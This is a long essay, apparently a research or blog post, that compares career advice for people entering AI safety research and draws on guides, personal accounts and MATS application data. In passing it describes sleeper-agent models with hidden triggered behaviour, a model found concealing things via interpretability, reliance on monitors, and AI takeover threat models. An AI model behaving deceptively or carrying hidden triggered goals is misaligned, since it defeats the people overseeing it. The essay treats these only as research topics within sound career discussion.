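In the comments, a recent graduate asked whether someone starting full-time should spend hours, days or weeks comparing agendas before choosing one. The graduate was concerned that what people learn depends on the agenda they choose, and that changing agenda later is hard. The question assumed that the person already understood the alignment problem from an introductory course.

Nanda didn't choose between research skills and views on AI risk. He said that one of the best ways to explore is to learn some of the basics. Many people who apply to work with him have never done interpretability before and spend a weekend on a small project. He expects this to teach them more about whether they want to do such work than a lot of reading would. He also recommended reading the key recent papers in each subfield, but he sees people trying to enter the field who spend all their time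 looking for the best possible thing to do and never start.

He also conceded that trying things out is less helpful for someone whose priority is to think deeply about theories of change. The graduate can learn from a weekend project whether she enjoys interpretability and is any good at it, but not whether interpretability will make AI safer, which is the question views-first advisers want her to ask.

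The graduate accepted the advice and described a familiar habit of following links until one article says "you should do this instead", believing it until the next article, and getting much less done as a result. Career guides contribute to this problem because reading them can easily take several weeks.

Nanda's advice also shows how quickly a research agenda taken from someone else can go out of date. In 2023 Ngo recommended case studies that find the algorithms inside networks, and work on superposition, the overlap of several concepts in the same neurons. Two years later, Nanda wrote that fully reverse engineering a model into something people can understand seemed "basically doomed", and he thought the field was near the end of a fad for small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating overlapping concepts. He remains optimistic about more modest uses of interpretability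 and still counts using sparse autoencoders among the essential techniques. So most of the skills someone learned from Ngo's list would still be useful, but she would have needed somebody to tell her which problems were no longer worth working on.

### A career review that divides the advice by role

80,000 Hours, which interviewed Shah and Nanda, puts AI safety last among the basics in its current career review, *AI safety technical research*. It advises newcomers to learn programming first, then calculus, linear algebra and some probability, then machine learning, and then to read about safety. It considers machine learning engineering practice more useful for empirical work, and knowledge of safety more useful for people who will lead empirical research or do theory. It says preparation may take several years, though exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields sometimes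 make the move in under a year.

The review suggests that would-be theorists spend perhaps 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic and another 10 to 100 trying to come up with new ideas on it. One of its example topics is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an advanced AI system to report honestly what it knows. The upper end of this range totals 200 hours, the same as Nanda allows for the basics of interpretability.

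80,000 Hours also gives engineers a reason to learn about risk early, besides choosing a research agenda. It says the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to get a job as one, probably at a leading AI company. Some people in AI safety think that working at these companies speeds up dangerous technology. A newcomer who follows skills-first advice may therefore have to decide, within a year or two, whether a job that would teach her a lot would also do harm. She can defer to others on that too, but 80,000 Hours reports that their views vary.

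A career adviser at the same organisation, who has spoken with hundreds of people wanting to work on AI risk, thinks everyone entering the field should start with a couple of dozen hours of reading, perhaps half an hour a day. After that, the adviser says, a newcomer should be able to talk with someone in the field for 30 minutes and come across as understanding the main problems and a few possible solutions. She should have some view on how fast AI will progress and which problems are most pressing, though she can hold these opinions loosely and defer to experts. Then she tests her skills in projects that fit into a weekend or a few evenings. The adviser thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months, but this estimate covers policy and operations as well as research.

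### Guides that start with the problem

*How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells newcomers to choose the problems they want to work on before they choose what to study, because different problems call for different skills. It recommends first getting an overview of the research agendas from an introductory course and researchers' own posts. According to the guide, the whole process, including the job search, should take about a year.

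The skills that follow, however, are much the same as in the practice-first guides. Everyone needs Python, PyTorch (a standard library for building neural networks), deep learning and linear algebra, and should understand how language models work, for which the guide recommends rebuilding GPT-2 from scratch. The choice of problem mainly affects which tools people learn next. People who want to test models for dangerous behaviour learn Inspect, a package for running evaluations, and people who want to do interpretability learn TransformerLens. The order therefore makes little difference to an engineer's first few months. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* also tells beginners to borrow research ideas from senior people, as Nanda does, because taste takes a long time to build, but it asks them to check regularly whether their whole subfield is "genuinely a good use of time".

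A former data scientist made a stronger case for developing views on AI risk in 2022, in advice written after spending about 75 hours getting started in alignment. They considered how a large influx of newcomers could go badly for the field, and assigned 70% of their concern to training many people in skills that don't help solve alignment, 20% to failing to support new talent, and 10% to distracting established researchers. They recommended reading the rationalist community's essays on clear thinking and taking an introductory alignment course, both while studying machine learning, so that newcomers don't have to choose which comes first.

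These numbers don't fit well with the rest of the advice. The author also wrote that beginners needn't worry much about learning the wrong things, because early skills carry over. The author worried more about people continuing work because they are good at it, the lock-in problem from the previous section. This risk is a reason to think hard before choosing a specialty, perhaps in the second half of the year, but a weaker reason to do so in the first month.

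### The hard core

One researcher, who has spent about a decade on what they consider the hardest part of alignment, gives very different advice from the others. The aim is to work out how to design an AGI that does what people would want. The researcher assumes that this may be harder than anything humanity has done and that nobody is close to knowing how to begin, but makes no assumption about whether AGI will resemble current AI systems.

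A newcomer should assume that she already defers to others on many important questions. She can't avoid this, but she should find out where she does it and gradually start to investigate for herself, beginning with the background assumptions that determine what she looks into. The main exercise is a game of building and breaking, in which she invents a complete proposal for a safe and useful AGI, then tries to find the fundamental reason it can't work. After breaking about five proposals, she does something else for a while, then comes up with one or two more and breaks those too, along with some from the literature. The researcher who recommends this exercise thinks people should do it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would.

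The researcher recommends working on whole proposals rather than components because someone working on one component can assume that another component handles the difficult part. People designing a monitor for an AI system, for example, may assume that the monitor can be trusted, and people trying to build a trustworthy monitor may assume that some other system checks it. Someone who writes out the whole scheme will notice that neither half solves the problem.

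This researcher warns that people who work on such questions get less funding, less mentorship and fewer collaborators. The researcher doesn't especially recommend the work, thinks stopping the development of more capable AI is more important, and tells readers who mainly want a job that the advice isn't for them.

### The timetables compared

| Advice | Whom it addresses | What comes first | Time it allows | When the large questions come |
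|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI safety career advice* | People set on alignment research who are not yet machine learning researchers | A mentor and replicating papers | Not stated | Eventually; Ngo supplies a list of agendas meanwhile |
| Nanda, 2025 | Newcomers to interpretability | Basic techniques, in code | Up to a month, then two to four weeks of mini-projects | When projects get longer |
| 80,000 Hours | People considering technical safety work | Programming, mathematics, machine learning | Under a year to several years | After machine learning; more for leads and theorists |
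| The career adviser | Anyone moving into AI safety | A couple of dozen hours of reading | About three months | At the start, loosely held |
| *How to be an AI safety research engineer* | Would-be research engineers | An overview of research agendas | About a year | At the start, and again for each project |
| The former data scientist | Beginners in alignment | An introductory course and essays on reasoning, alongside machine learning | Not stated | Throughout |
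| The researcher on the hard core | People attempting the central problem | Inventing and breaking whole proposals | Years | At once and constantly |

Except for the one in the last row, the guides that put the problem first recommend spending little time on it. A couple of dozen hours is just over 1% of a 2,000-hour working year, and the eight-week introductory course takes 40 hours, or 2%. Rogers-Smith's 500 hours of active reading would take a quarter of the year.

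These smaller figures change the result of the earlier calculation. Plan B took three months of the newcomer's time, so when 90% of general skills carried over, she needed a 36% chance of choosing a useful direction. A 40-hour course takes about a quarter of a month, which leaves her 11.76 months to build skills that match her direction. She would then need a chance of about 28%, slightly below the 30% that general opinion in the field would give her.

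She could also adopt the field's opinion right after the course, at the start of the year instead of the end. Her direction would be no better than under Plan A, but her skills would fit it. The year would be worth 3.53 instead of 3.24, or 3.53 instead of 1.80 if only half of general skills carry over. This gain comes from choosing early and doesn't require an inside view. It assumes that the field's opinion won't change much during the year, and Nanda's remarks on fads are a reason to doubt that.

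### Different readers and real disagreements

Much of the apparent conflict between the guides comes from their different audiences. Ngo writes for people who have already decided to do alignment research. 80,000 Hours writes partly for people who haven't decided and need to know what the risks are before they can. Nanda writes for people who have chosen interpretability, at least for now, and only towards the end suggests that those who came for safety reasons look at less crowded areas such as AI control and scalable oversight.

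Someone who has taught AI safety for three years gives different advice depending on students' motives. Students who want to do as much good as possible should study trends in AI progress and compare threat models in detail. Students who want a career or enjoyable research can focus on getting good at their work, as long as they find a place where someone else is thinking about why the work matters. This is close to the distinction between leads and contributors, but it depends on what people want from the job rather than how much control they have over it, so a contributor may still want to know whether the work helps.

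Ngo gives similar advice for governance research, even though governance researchers mostly don't need machine learning. He advises people to pick one topic out of about two dozen, such as tracking computer chips, and to write about it as they learn. Within six months, he thinks, a person with no background could plausibly advance the state of knowledge about how that topic bears on AGI. He calls starting with strategy research a bad plan because he thinks people reason better about strategy when they know some subject in detail, whether or not that subject involves programming.

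Other disagreements remain even when two authors advise the same person. Ngo would tell a mathematically gifted student who wants to work on the hardest part of the problem to interact regularly with neural networks and to treat her ideas as useless until they become theorems or code. The researcher on the hard core would tell her that people who stick to neat empirical and mathematical questions are choosing them because they are easier to work on. Which advice is better depends on how AGI will be built, which neither author can settle yet. Experience with current systems is likely to be valuable if AGI is built in much the same way, but if AGI is very different, much of that experience may not transfer, and years spent on it could even give her false confidence.

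The guides agree more than one might expect about how many people should try. Ngo says success in alignment theory seems to need exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions. He isn't optimistic that any of the theoretical agendas he lists will work, but thinks even a partial success could matter a great deal.

Authors also differ over whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. A researcher who has worked on sleeper agents (models that behave well until a trigger sets off hidden bad behaviour) suspects that this explains part of the disagreement about how to choose projects. If the field has plenty of good ideas, beginners who can run experiments are useful at once and lose little by deferring to others, but if it lacks good ideas, training more people to carry out the existing ones won't help much.

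### What coding agents have changed

Most of this advice assumes that the newcomer will write her own code. By late 2025, AI agents that could write and run programs with little supervision had changed how research teams work, and some authors revised their advice. But the 80,000 Hours career review still recommends free Python courses to complete beginners and doesn't mention AI coding tools.

Nanda had partly changed his advice by September 2025. He wrote that the researchers he had mentored six months earlier were much better than those of twelve months earlier, and credited a good part of the improvement to better language models. He considers it a mistake to do research without them. During the month of basics, he lets newcomers get a lot of help from a model with the code, provided they can correctly explain each technique. To check this, he suggests that they give a language model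 their explanation as though somebody else had written it and ask for criticism, because models tend to flatter people about their own work. He cautions that industry labs expect much stronger engineering than his month provides.

Job interviews have changed more slowly than the work. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, written before coding agents were common, already distinguished the programming skills people need to do a job from those they need to get it. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* describes a wider gap, since people now routinely write code with language models but applicants to the competitive fellowships often have to write good code without one. It recommends practising on LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles, only when applying somewhere that tests for it.

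MATS Research, which runs a mentored fellowship, conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 about what employers want. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got far more out of AI agents than junior ones because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted what the agent wrote and ended up with tangled programs that somebody had to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and would put more weight on research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

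MATS Research still considers bootcamp-style training in machine learning important, but it also wants researchers to have a broad picture of the field, including which threat models are plausible, which agendas address them and what those agendas assume. It now asks all researchers to do some of the preparation once expected of research leads.

These are impressions from interviews, and predictions about hiring can easily be wrong. A reader who asked whether the organisation's 2024 report had held up was told that nobody had formally checked, although the broad picture seemed right. At the time of the interviews, employers still strongly preferred people who quickly run experiments on established agendas, though they expected to need them less later.

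Africa (2026) goes further in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, arguing that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, so the main bottlenecks in alignment research are now turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. AI can suggest ways of making a question precise, but he thinks it can't yet judge whether the result captures the original worry, and that this is unlikely to change within 18 months. He wants the field to stop funding implementation capacity. That would be better for senior researchers with good judgement than for beginners, who may lose the kind of job in which people used to develop that judgement.

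Agents seem to shorten the time a beginner needs before she can run an experiment, but they don't obviously help her judge whether a threat model is right. Starting Nanda's throwaway projects sooner and doing more of them is therefore a more natural response than putting views first, because she can practise choosing and checking experiments while an agent writes much of the code. If agents make a year of programming practice less valuable, a smaller share of early skills carries over, which favours Plan B in the earlier calculation. But the same interviews show that programming still matters, since people who can't tell good code from bad get less from an agent.

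Faster AI progress also affects how long people should prepare. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Todd, a cofounder of the organisation behind the career review, argues that AI research and development could be automated within a few years. He wants people to weigh that urgency against their career stage, because a new graduate has far less influence than a senior official. According to the career review, the decision to do a PhD doesn't depend much on when transformative AI arrives, because personal fit matters more, PhD students can do useful research, and they can leave if events speed up. But a student who starts a five-year PhD in 2026 will finish in 2031, and on Todd's account much of the research she is training to do might be automated by then.

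### Why agreement between guides is weak evidence

Several of these guides draw on each other. Rogers-Smith took most of his list of role requirements from Shah. 80,000 Hours says it based its review largely on Rogers-Smith's guide, and Shah was among the people who checked the review. A newcomer who finds the same division between leads and contributors in all three has found one opinion, Shah's, which the others thought worth repeating. Ngo also sends his readers to Nanda's introduction, and many of the guides recommend the same few courses. The researcher on the hard core is more independent and disagrees with nearly all of them.

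Authors also tend to recommend routes like their own. Nanda, who has no PhD, thinks PhDs are often a bad idea, but says he is somewhat biased. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises newcomers to start with a course from BlueDot, an organisation that runs introductory courses, and to prove that they care. Its author taught BlueDot material at a university and then got a job there. The researcher who worked on sleeper agents tells people who don't like their research to ignore their advice on choosing projects.

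Ngo is a partial exception. He says he found his own fit working on the question of what the best argument is that AGI will be misaligned, and the threat-modelling paper he most often recommends is his own. Yet he steers juniors away from conceptual work. This may make his advice more credible, since he isn't just generalising from his own career. He may also have watched many people fail at what he managed to do.

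Few authors report what happened to the people they advised. The career adviser says that almost everyone who found work in AI safety had followed the recommended steps, but not how many followed the steps and found nothing. Nanda says that people new to interpretability often publish at a top conference within a few months in his programme, but he selected them from many applicants and met them every week. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* puts the chance of getting a job after a BlueDot course at around 30%, but gives no source and no estimate of how many of those people would have found one anyway. The researcher on the hard core describes their record as a mentor as "unknown success".

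The guides are more reliable about things their writers can observe directly. Nanda has watched many beginners and can tell whether they get stuck on reading papers, and people who hire engineers know what they test for. Whether an early threat model leads to better research five years later is much harder to observe, and none of the guide writers has followed a group of newcomers long enough to find out.

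## How researchers say they came to their views

Several people who went into AI safety, or tried to, have described how their views changed over the following years. Their accounts can show that such changes happen and suggest why, but they can't show how often they happen or how the same person's views would have developed on a different path.

### Nanda's year of internships

Nanda began taking AI safety seriously in the last year of his undergraduate degree. He accepted the rough argument that something smarter than people is frightening, but he knew little about the work. He had the impression that some people proved theorems at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation, and that others did something about safety at the big AI companies. He could also go into quantitative finance, which he already knew he would enjoy.

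Then Nanda heard that he needed an inside view. He describes himself as anxious and bad at dealing with uncertainty, and he took the advice to mean that he had to work out for himself whether AI risk was real and which research direction was best. He thought he had to finish this before he graduated, in case he took a permanent job on the wrong thing. He also thought it was low-status to work on something because clever people endorsed it. But clever people disagreed about the research directions, so most of them must have been wrong, and he was trying to find the right answer in a few months. He came to dread the subject and almost gave up on the field.

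Nanda never solved it. After graduating, he realised he could try safety research for a year or two and go back to finance if it didn't work out. He did three internships in a row: mathematical safety work at the Future of Humanity Institute, research on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He also took an introductory course and tried to ask every researcher he met how their work was supposed to matter. To learn from such conversations, he mainly repeats the argument in his own words and asks what he has got wrong, which also shows him where he is only deferring. One OpenAI researcher said he had started his own work without clear views and formed them gradually in a research environment, which Nanda found a great help.

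At the end of the year, Nanda joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, although he wasn't sure it was his best option. A few months later he was sure he had chosen well. His ideas about how interpretability might reduce risk were getting clearer as he did research and talked to colleagues, but they still had large gaps, and he deferred to others on some points. He thinks the gaps don't hold back his work much in the short term. He suggests that people spend about 10% of their time on strategy and high-level thinking, which fits his experience, since he made most of his progress on his views while doing other things.

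Nanda's case shows that someone can start doing good research before settling the large questions. It is weaker evidence for learning skills first and thinking about risk later, because he spent the whole year asking people about their theories of change and worked alongside researchers who could answer him.

### The same story three years later

Nanda mentioned different events when he told the story again in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said he had come across the arguments for AI safety at about 14, through Harry Potter fan fiction, and had found them reasonable. He then did nothing about them "for a very long time". A careers call with 80,000 Hours annoyed him because the adviser kept telling him to work on AI safety, but it also put him in touch with established researchers. He was struck that they were sensible people in respectable jobs whose research made sense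 to him, and he began to see AI safety as a possible career.

He also said he hadn't much enjoyed any of the three internships, but they had convinced him that the problem was real and that he could do useful work on it. He fell in love with interpretability at Anthropic. In this version, he didn't mention the pressure to form an inside view or say that it had nearly driven him away.

Nanda's two accounts are compatible. He picked out different things because in 2022 he was writing an essay about inside views, and in 2025 he was answering a question about how he chose his career. But a newcomer could conclude from the essay that she should stop trying to settle everything in advance, and from the interview that she should meet people who do the work and look for research she enjoys.

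Nanda also says in the interview that he believed the arguments for about seven years before he acted on them. Believing that AI was dangerous wasn't enough to get him started, because he had no idea what safety researchers did or whether he could be one.

### Views from practice and views from reflection

Shah briefly described how he formed his views in a reply to Nanda's later post. Nanda had warned newcomers that they wouldn't form inside views by locking themselves in a room for months and meditating on safety. Shah answered that this was more or less how he had formed his. He read what others had written and talked to other junior doctoral students at CHAI who were also trying to orient themselves. He did some safety research at the time, but thinks it was mostly irrelevant to forming his views.

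The two men are partly talking about different kinds of view. People form *views from practice* by doing a kind of work and seeing what succeeds. These views are mostly about the work itself, such as which interpretability methods give misleading results. People form *views from reflection* by reading, thinking and arguing. These can cover questions that nobody's daily work tests, such as whether an AI system could take power and what would stop it. Shah claims that practice produces the first kind and contributes little to the second.

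Nanda's later career fits this fairly well. By 2025 he was leading the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had firm opinions about its methods. Yet he told 80,000 Hours that he refuses to say publicly how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or when he expects AGI. He worries that people would adopt his numbers without asking whether being good at interpretability means he knows anything about timelines. He also thinks the numbers matter little for what the field should do, because AGI could plausibly come very soon, in 10 to 20 years, or much later, and the field needs plans for each case. He may well have private estimates, but he doesn't claim his research gave him special authority on these questions.

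Shah says that forming his views this way took months, but not how many. Three months of full-time work would be about 500 hours, and a researcher who spent 10% of a 2,000-hour year on such thinking would need two and a half years to match that.

Shah also wasn't thinking alone, despite the locked room. He was in a doctoral programme on AI safety with other students to argue with, while a newcomer who reads at home for three months has nobody to point out her misunderstandings. Shah asked Nanda what fraction of people who try to build inside views run into the sort of trouble Nanda had, because he often encourages people to try. Their two stories can't show how common that trouble is.

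### Machine learning skills and no view

Someone who follows skills-first advice for several years might end up like Ada, a data scientist in Finland who helped run her local effective altruism group and wrote the 2022 essay *How I failed to form views on AI safety*. She had a master's degree in computer science with a focus on machine learning and had worked in the area for about five years, but she still had no settled opinion about AI risk.

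At university Ada had learned that AI was just statistics and programming, and that the real dangers were biased data, surveillance, military uses and lost jobs. When a member of the group first raised AI risk with her, she spent an hour over lunch explaining to him how machine learning works. In 2019 another member recommended some technical papers and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Ada thought the paper she found was a list of good engineering habits that companies would adopt anyway, and she soon gave up on the book. She told the group that she would worry about people misusing AI instead, but she did nothing about that either.

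Ada describes three strategies for avoiding the question of whether AI risk was important. First, she said she didn't know enough to have an opinion, which let her like the rest of effective altruism without explaining why she disagreed with its concern about AI risk. Later she decided she wasn't talented enough to work on it, so its importance didn't matter. An 80,000 Hours podcast convinced her that the work required a PhD from a particular group at a top university, though another student took the same passage to mean that motivated people didn't need a PhD. Finally, she told herself that other risks, such as pandemics, were more likely. She grew suspicious of this when she noticed that she found catastrophes likely only in fields she knew nothing about.

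For a while she also thought that effective altruists and engineers used "AI" to mean two unrelated things, and that her skills were therefore irrelevant to safety. She had to drop this idea when she saw an ad for a safety bootcamp that taught roughly what she did at work every day.

Ada decided to study the subject properly in 2021, partly because other people had started deferring to her. One told her that they now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem worried. This resembles the information cascades that Nanda wants to avoid, except that Ada, at the start of the chain, had no real opinion. Finishing *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about the values of aliens elsewhere in a multiverse. She preferred *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It persuaded her that people could study the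 problem sensibly, though she thought any solution was far from the methods she knew.

She then joined the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme, where she noticed that she felt relieved after each meeting because nobody had caught her out. In discussions she had been playing a version of herself who was comfortable with the jargon and happy to speculate about future systems, which she calls being "AI safety compatible". Playing this character let her take part but kept her from her own intuitions, so a new argument might change the character's views without changing hers.

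Ada was also afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, because that would mean a movement she loved had made an enormous mistake. She would have to hide her opinion or risk losing people's cooperation, and she might have to leave. If she concluded that AI risk was crucial, she would probably try to change jobs, which she could live with. She asked her friends whether they would still like her if she decided to stop thinking about the question, and they said yes. She came to think that she was putting most of the pressure on herself.

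Her skills were of some use in these debates. She complained that the course materials described an AI agent as deceiving its developers when the human evaluators had simply judged its behaviour badly. The course's designer replied under the essay, agreed that the wording was ambiguous, and rewrote the passage. But her skills, two books and a course didn't give her a view of the overall risk, so her case is also a problem for people who advise building views first.

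Ada was surrounded by different people than Nanda was, which may matter more than the order. She learned machine learning at university and then used it at a consulting firm. Her teachers and colleagues mostly didn't take AI risk seriously, and she had little contact with professional safety researchers. When she asked friends in her group what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had always known AI risk was important. The three people she found on the course who had come to safety with a machine learning background all named *Superintelligence*, the book that had put her off.

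However, people can be convinced quickly without having an inside view. One commenter on the essay had accepted the arguments in *Superintelligence* almost at once, but found that learning more about AI safety had left them with fewer principled views of their own, and that they mostly went along with the average opinion of people they respected.

### Trying to settle one's views first

*Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI*, posted around the end of 2024, describes an attempt to decide on a direction before building more skills. The author had worked for a year on a project for MIRI. People at MIRI traditionally say that their research is very hard and unpleasant, but that nobody else's has a chance of making AI safe. After the year, the author agreed with the first claim but wasn't convinced of the second, and set out to settle it by reading, writing and talking to people.

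The author planned to stop and reassess at the end of September. By then, they still didn't know what to do next. They felt that a little more thinking would bring everything together, so they carried on without a new deadline. For two more months they listed the questions their decision depended on, wrote dialogues with themselves, and got less and less done. They were embarrassed to have so little to show and stopped wanting to talk to people.

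Since they couldn't choose skills to suit the research they wanted to do, they decided to build skills first and learn whatever someone was offering to teach. In January they went to London for ARENA, a bootcamp in machine learning engineering, having mostly given up on forming a coherent view of AI risk soon. They easily worked ten-hour days there and enjoyed it. In the evenings or between exercises they tried to explain their half-formed ideas to other participants, and within a couple of weeks the ideas began to fit together. A researcher from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, then helped them build a first version of an experiment over a weekend. By the end of the month, the author had a clearer picture of which research mattered, a specific question that would help them decide between MIRI's kind of work and other kinds, and a way to test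 it.

Skills-first advisers could use this as a model case, since months of trying to form a view failed and a month of engineering succeeded. But the author says that at the bootcamp they explained a "huge pile of disorganized insights" to new people, most of which came from the year at MIRI and the three months of thinking. Another participant who arrived without those insights might have left with better engineering skills and no view at all. The author also gives a good deal of credit to the people around them and to no longer feeling that they had to work everything out at once.

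The bad months left the author so wary of sitting down to think that they avoided planning when they later led a small research team, and the team spent too long on work that rested on faulty assumptions. The author did better with their next team, and by the end of the year they were comfortable focusing on technical skills and leaving their larger views for later.

### Regretting the other order

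Another researcher regrets thinking about risk too late. After four years in AI safety, they wrote that they had spent months telling people they could work on interpretability without seriously asking how it would prevent a catastrophe. When they presented risk models and then interpretability research at a workshop in Paris, someone asked what the point of the interpretability research was. The researcher froze, then gave an answer about understanding systems better that they didn't really believe.

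Later they worked backwards from a disaster, asking what steps would have prevented it, and couldn't connect their own research to any of them. They moved into policy, and their views changed again. They had argued publicly that testing AI models for dangerous abilities might do more harm than good, because no company had ever had to act on the results. Two years later, their organisation was running such tests under the European Union's AI Act, which they thought had given the tests some legal force.

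The interpretability work may not have been a mistake. A reader replied that interpretability may let people tell an AI system with bad goals from one with good goals, and cited a case in which Anthropic used it to find signs of concealment inside a model. The researcher may have been wrong to think the connection was missing, but they regret never having looked for it. The threat map that Shlegeris recommends would have shown them the gap in an evening.

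People can also wait too long. One person had planned since 2015 to work on AI safety and studied computer science for that reason. They then took a job in cybersecurity because they thought they should first establish themselves and earn some money. They had thought they had "all the time in the world", but by autumn 2022 they were frustrated that they had put off safety work. They left that autumn and spent the next year on a grant learning to do alignment research.

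### A list that took ten minutes

*Evolution of my AI safety threat models* describes a much quicker way to start. In June 2025, the author had known about AI risk for four years but suddenly realised that they had only a vague anxiety and couldn't say what the threats were. They wrote a list in about ten minutes. It contained powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, economic disruption, misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a world war fought with AI.

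The author revised the list in March 2026 for a lecture to master's students, who needed something more concrete than a warning that things were going badly. The author merged war into misuse, since people would be responsible for both. Economic disruption became part of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of the world bit by bit without anyone intending it.

Three months later, the author sorted the threats by two questions: whether the harm comes from people's intentions or the AI system's, and whether one actor is responsible or many. Sorting them this way revealed dangers that weren't on the list, such as many AI systems causing harm together, and showed that misuse needs different remedies depending on who does it. Releasing a model openly gives lone criminals more to work with, but keeping it closed could give a state or company a large advantage.

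The author reached these views by reflection and wrote the first version quickly. Nanda recommends a longer version of the exercise, in which people spend an hour writing out the case for working on AI safety and then argue against it. The list's author doesn't say whether the list changed what they worked on, and organising it better wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

### Whose stories are missing

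People who leave the field rarely write about it, so published accounts can make one order look better or worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 newcomers build skills first and 300 are still in the field five years later, while another 1,000 start with threat models and only 100 stay. If one in ten of those who stay writes an account, and one in a hundred of those who leave, readers will find 30 success stories and 7 others from the skills-first group, and 10 success stories and 9 others from the views-first group. About 81% of the skills-first accounts and 53% of the views-first accounts will be success stories, although the true success rates are 30% and 10%. Both orders will look far better than they are, and the skills-first success rate will look about one and a half times the views-first rate instead of three times.

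Interviews can avoid part of this problem by including people who wouldn't have volunteered a story. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts how they expected human-level AI to turn out and what the field should do about it. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. But the interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and thought the field was more divided on important questions than outsiders might suppose. So people with years in the field don't all agree, however they formed their views. The interviews still leave out people who gave up on the field.

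Even people who do write can misremember how they came to their views. Ada warns that some events she describes happened years earlier and that others may remember them differently. Dated records help. She could quote her 2021 chat messages about *Superintelligence*, and the researcher who wrote the threat list still had the 2025 version to compare with later ones. Nanda's 2022 essay is closer to the events than his interview, but when he wrote it he already knew that joining Anthropic had worked out well.

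Nobody has tried both orders, but one researcher who joined a safety group straight after university has tried to compare that path with the alternative. They had expected the field to make much more sense from the inside, but found unresolved questions and some mistakes in its basic premises. They now think that for most people in their position, spending a year or two as a research engineer elsewhere first would have been about as good. A reader asked whether they would have discovered those problems that way. The reader also thought that, in this researcher's case, engineering skill had mattered less than philosophical thinking and finding out what sort of work suited them.

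## What applications and interviews ask about AI risk

In the calculation of a year's preparation, newcomers did best with weekly guidance from a good mentor. Many will have to apply for a mentor before the training starts. If a programme asks applicants what they think about AI risk, they have to answer before it has helped them form an opinion. Someone who has followed skills-first advice may have to take a position on the large questions anyway.

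MATS, the fellowship that interviewed employers about what they want, has published a good deal about how it selects people, and some applicants have described the process too. MATS accepts only about 4–7% of applicants, so other programmes may ask for less.

### What applicants have to supply

The first stage of the MATS application for winter 2027 required two long answers of about 200 to 600 words each, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. Some tracks added up to three questions. An applicant accepted to the previous intake wrote in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that the two essays at this stage covered past work and how applicants think about AI safety.

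On its summer 2026 form, MATS asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks. Each ranking got a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference order. Applicants also listed the AI safety courses and programmes they had taken part in and said how long they had been involved.

Applicants who pass the first stage apply to *streams*, small groups working under one or more mentors, and mentors want different things. In MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* track, the mentors of one stream ask applicants to sharpen a suggested project or propose their own, and expect them to arrive with "inner conviction" about a starting point. The mentors of a stream on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn, look for publications by default, though MATS tells applicants that they don't need to have heard of the theory. Nanda selects mainly on a work sample, for which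 applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem of their choice, according to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*.

People who want money or time for their own research have to say more about risk. MATS requires every applicant to its Residency, which is for longer projects, to submit a plan that explains the project's theory of change. In a guide for its fellows, MATS also warns that they will have to think about their project's threat model and theory of change when they apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks.

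| Application | What applicants supply | Account of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| MATS general form, summer 2026 | A ranking of AI risks and a record of past involvement | Yes, about risk in general |
| MATS general form, autumn 2026 | Essays on past work and on AI safety | Yes, about risk in general |
| MATS Residency | A plan, a work sample and short answers | Yes, for the proposed project |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A proposal for future work | Yes, for the proposed project |
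| MATS strategy stream | A project, their own or a sharpened one | Indirectly, through the project |
| MATS singular learning theory stream | Evidence of research ability | None mentioned |
| Nanda's MATS stream | About 12 hours of research | None mentioned |
| Anthropic Fellows | Evidence that they can carry out research | None mentioned |

Two of these eight applications call for a view of AI risk in general, two call for a threat model or theory of change for a particular project, and one calls for a project that implies a view of AI risk. The other three focus on research ability, though people applying to a MATS stream normally fill in the general form as well.

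Programmes tend to ask more about applicants' views on AI risk when applicants propose their own projects. In the Anthropic Fellows programme, a four-month placement, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. Anthropic says it cares much more about the ability to execute research than about credentials. A Residency applicant proposes her own work, so nobody else can be expected to know why it matters. This fits Rogers-Smith's distinction between leads and contributors.

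The timing also differs within MATS. In 2025, fellows wrote their threat model and theory of change after admission, in a research plan that *Apply to MATS 8.0* lists as the programme's first milestone. They could talk to a mentor while working on them, which a Residency applicant may not be able to do.

### Scoring agreement

Of these questions, only the risk-ranking one has published results. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned working analysis of about 2,200 applications from summer 2026, says that MATS cares whether applicants are working on AI safety "for the right reasons". It compares each applicant's score with whether any stream later listed that person as someone it wanted.

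Streams listed 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose rankings were closest to the reference order, and 3.8% of the fifth whose rankings were furthest from it. A randomly chosen listed applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unlisted one about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same comparison gave 60% for applicants' years of involvement. It gave 53%, barely better than guessing, for the number of kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in.

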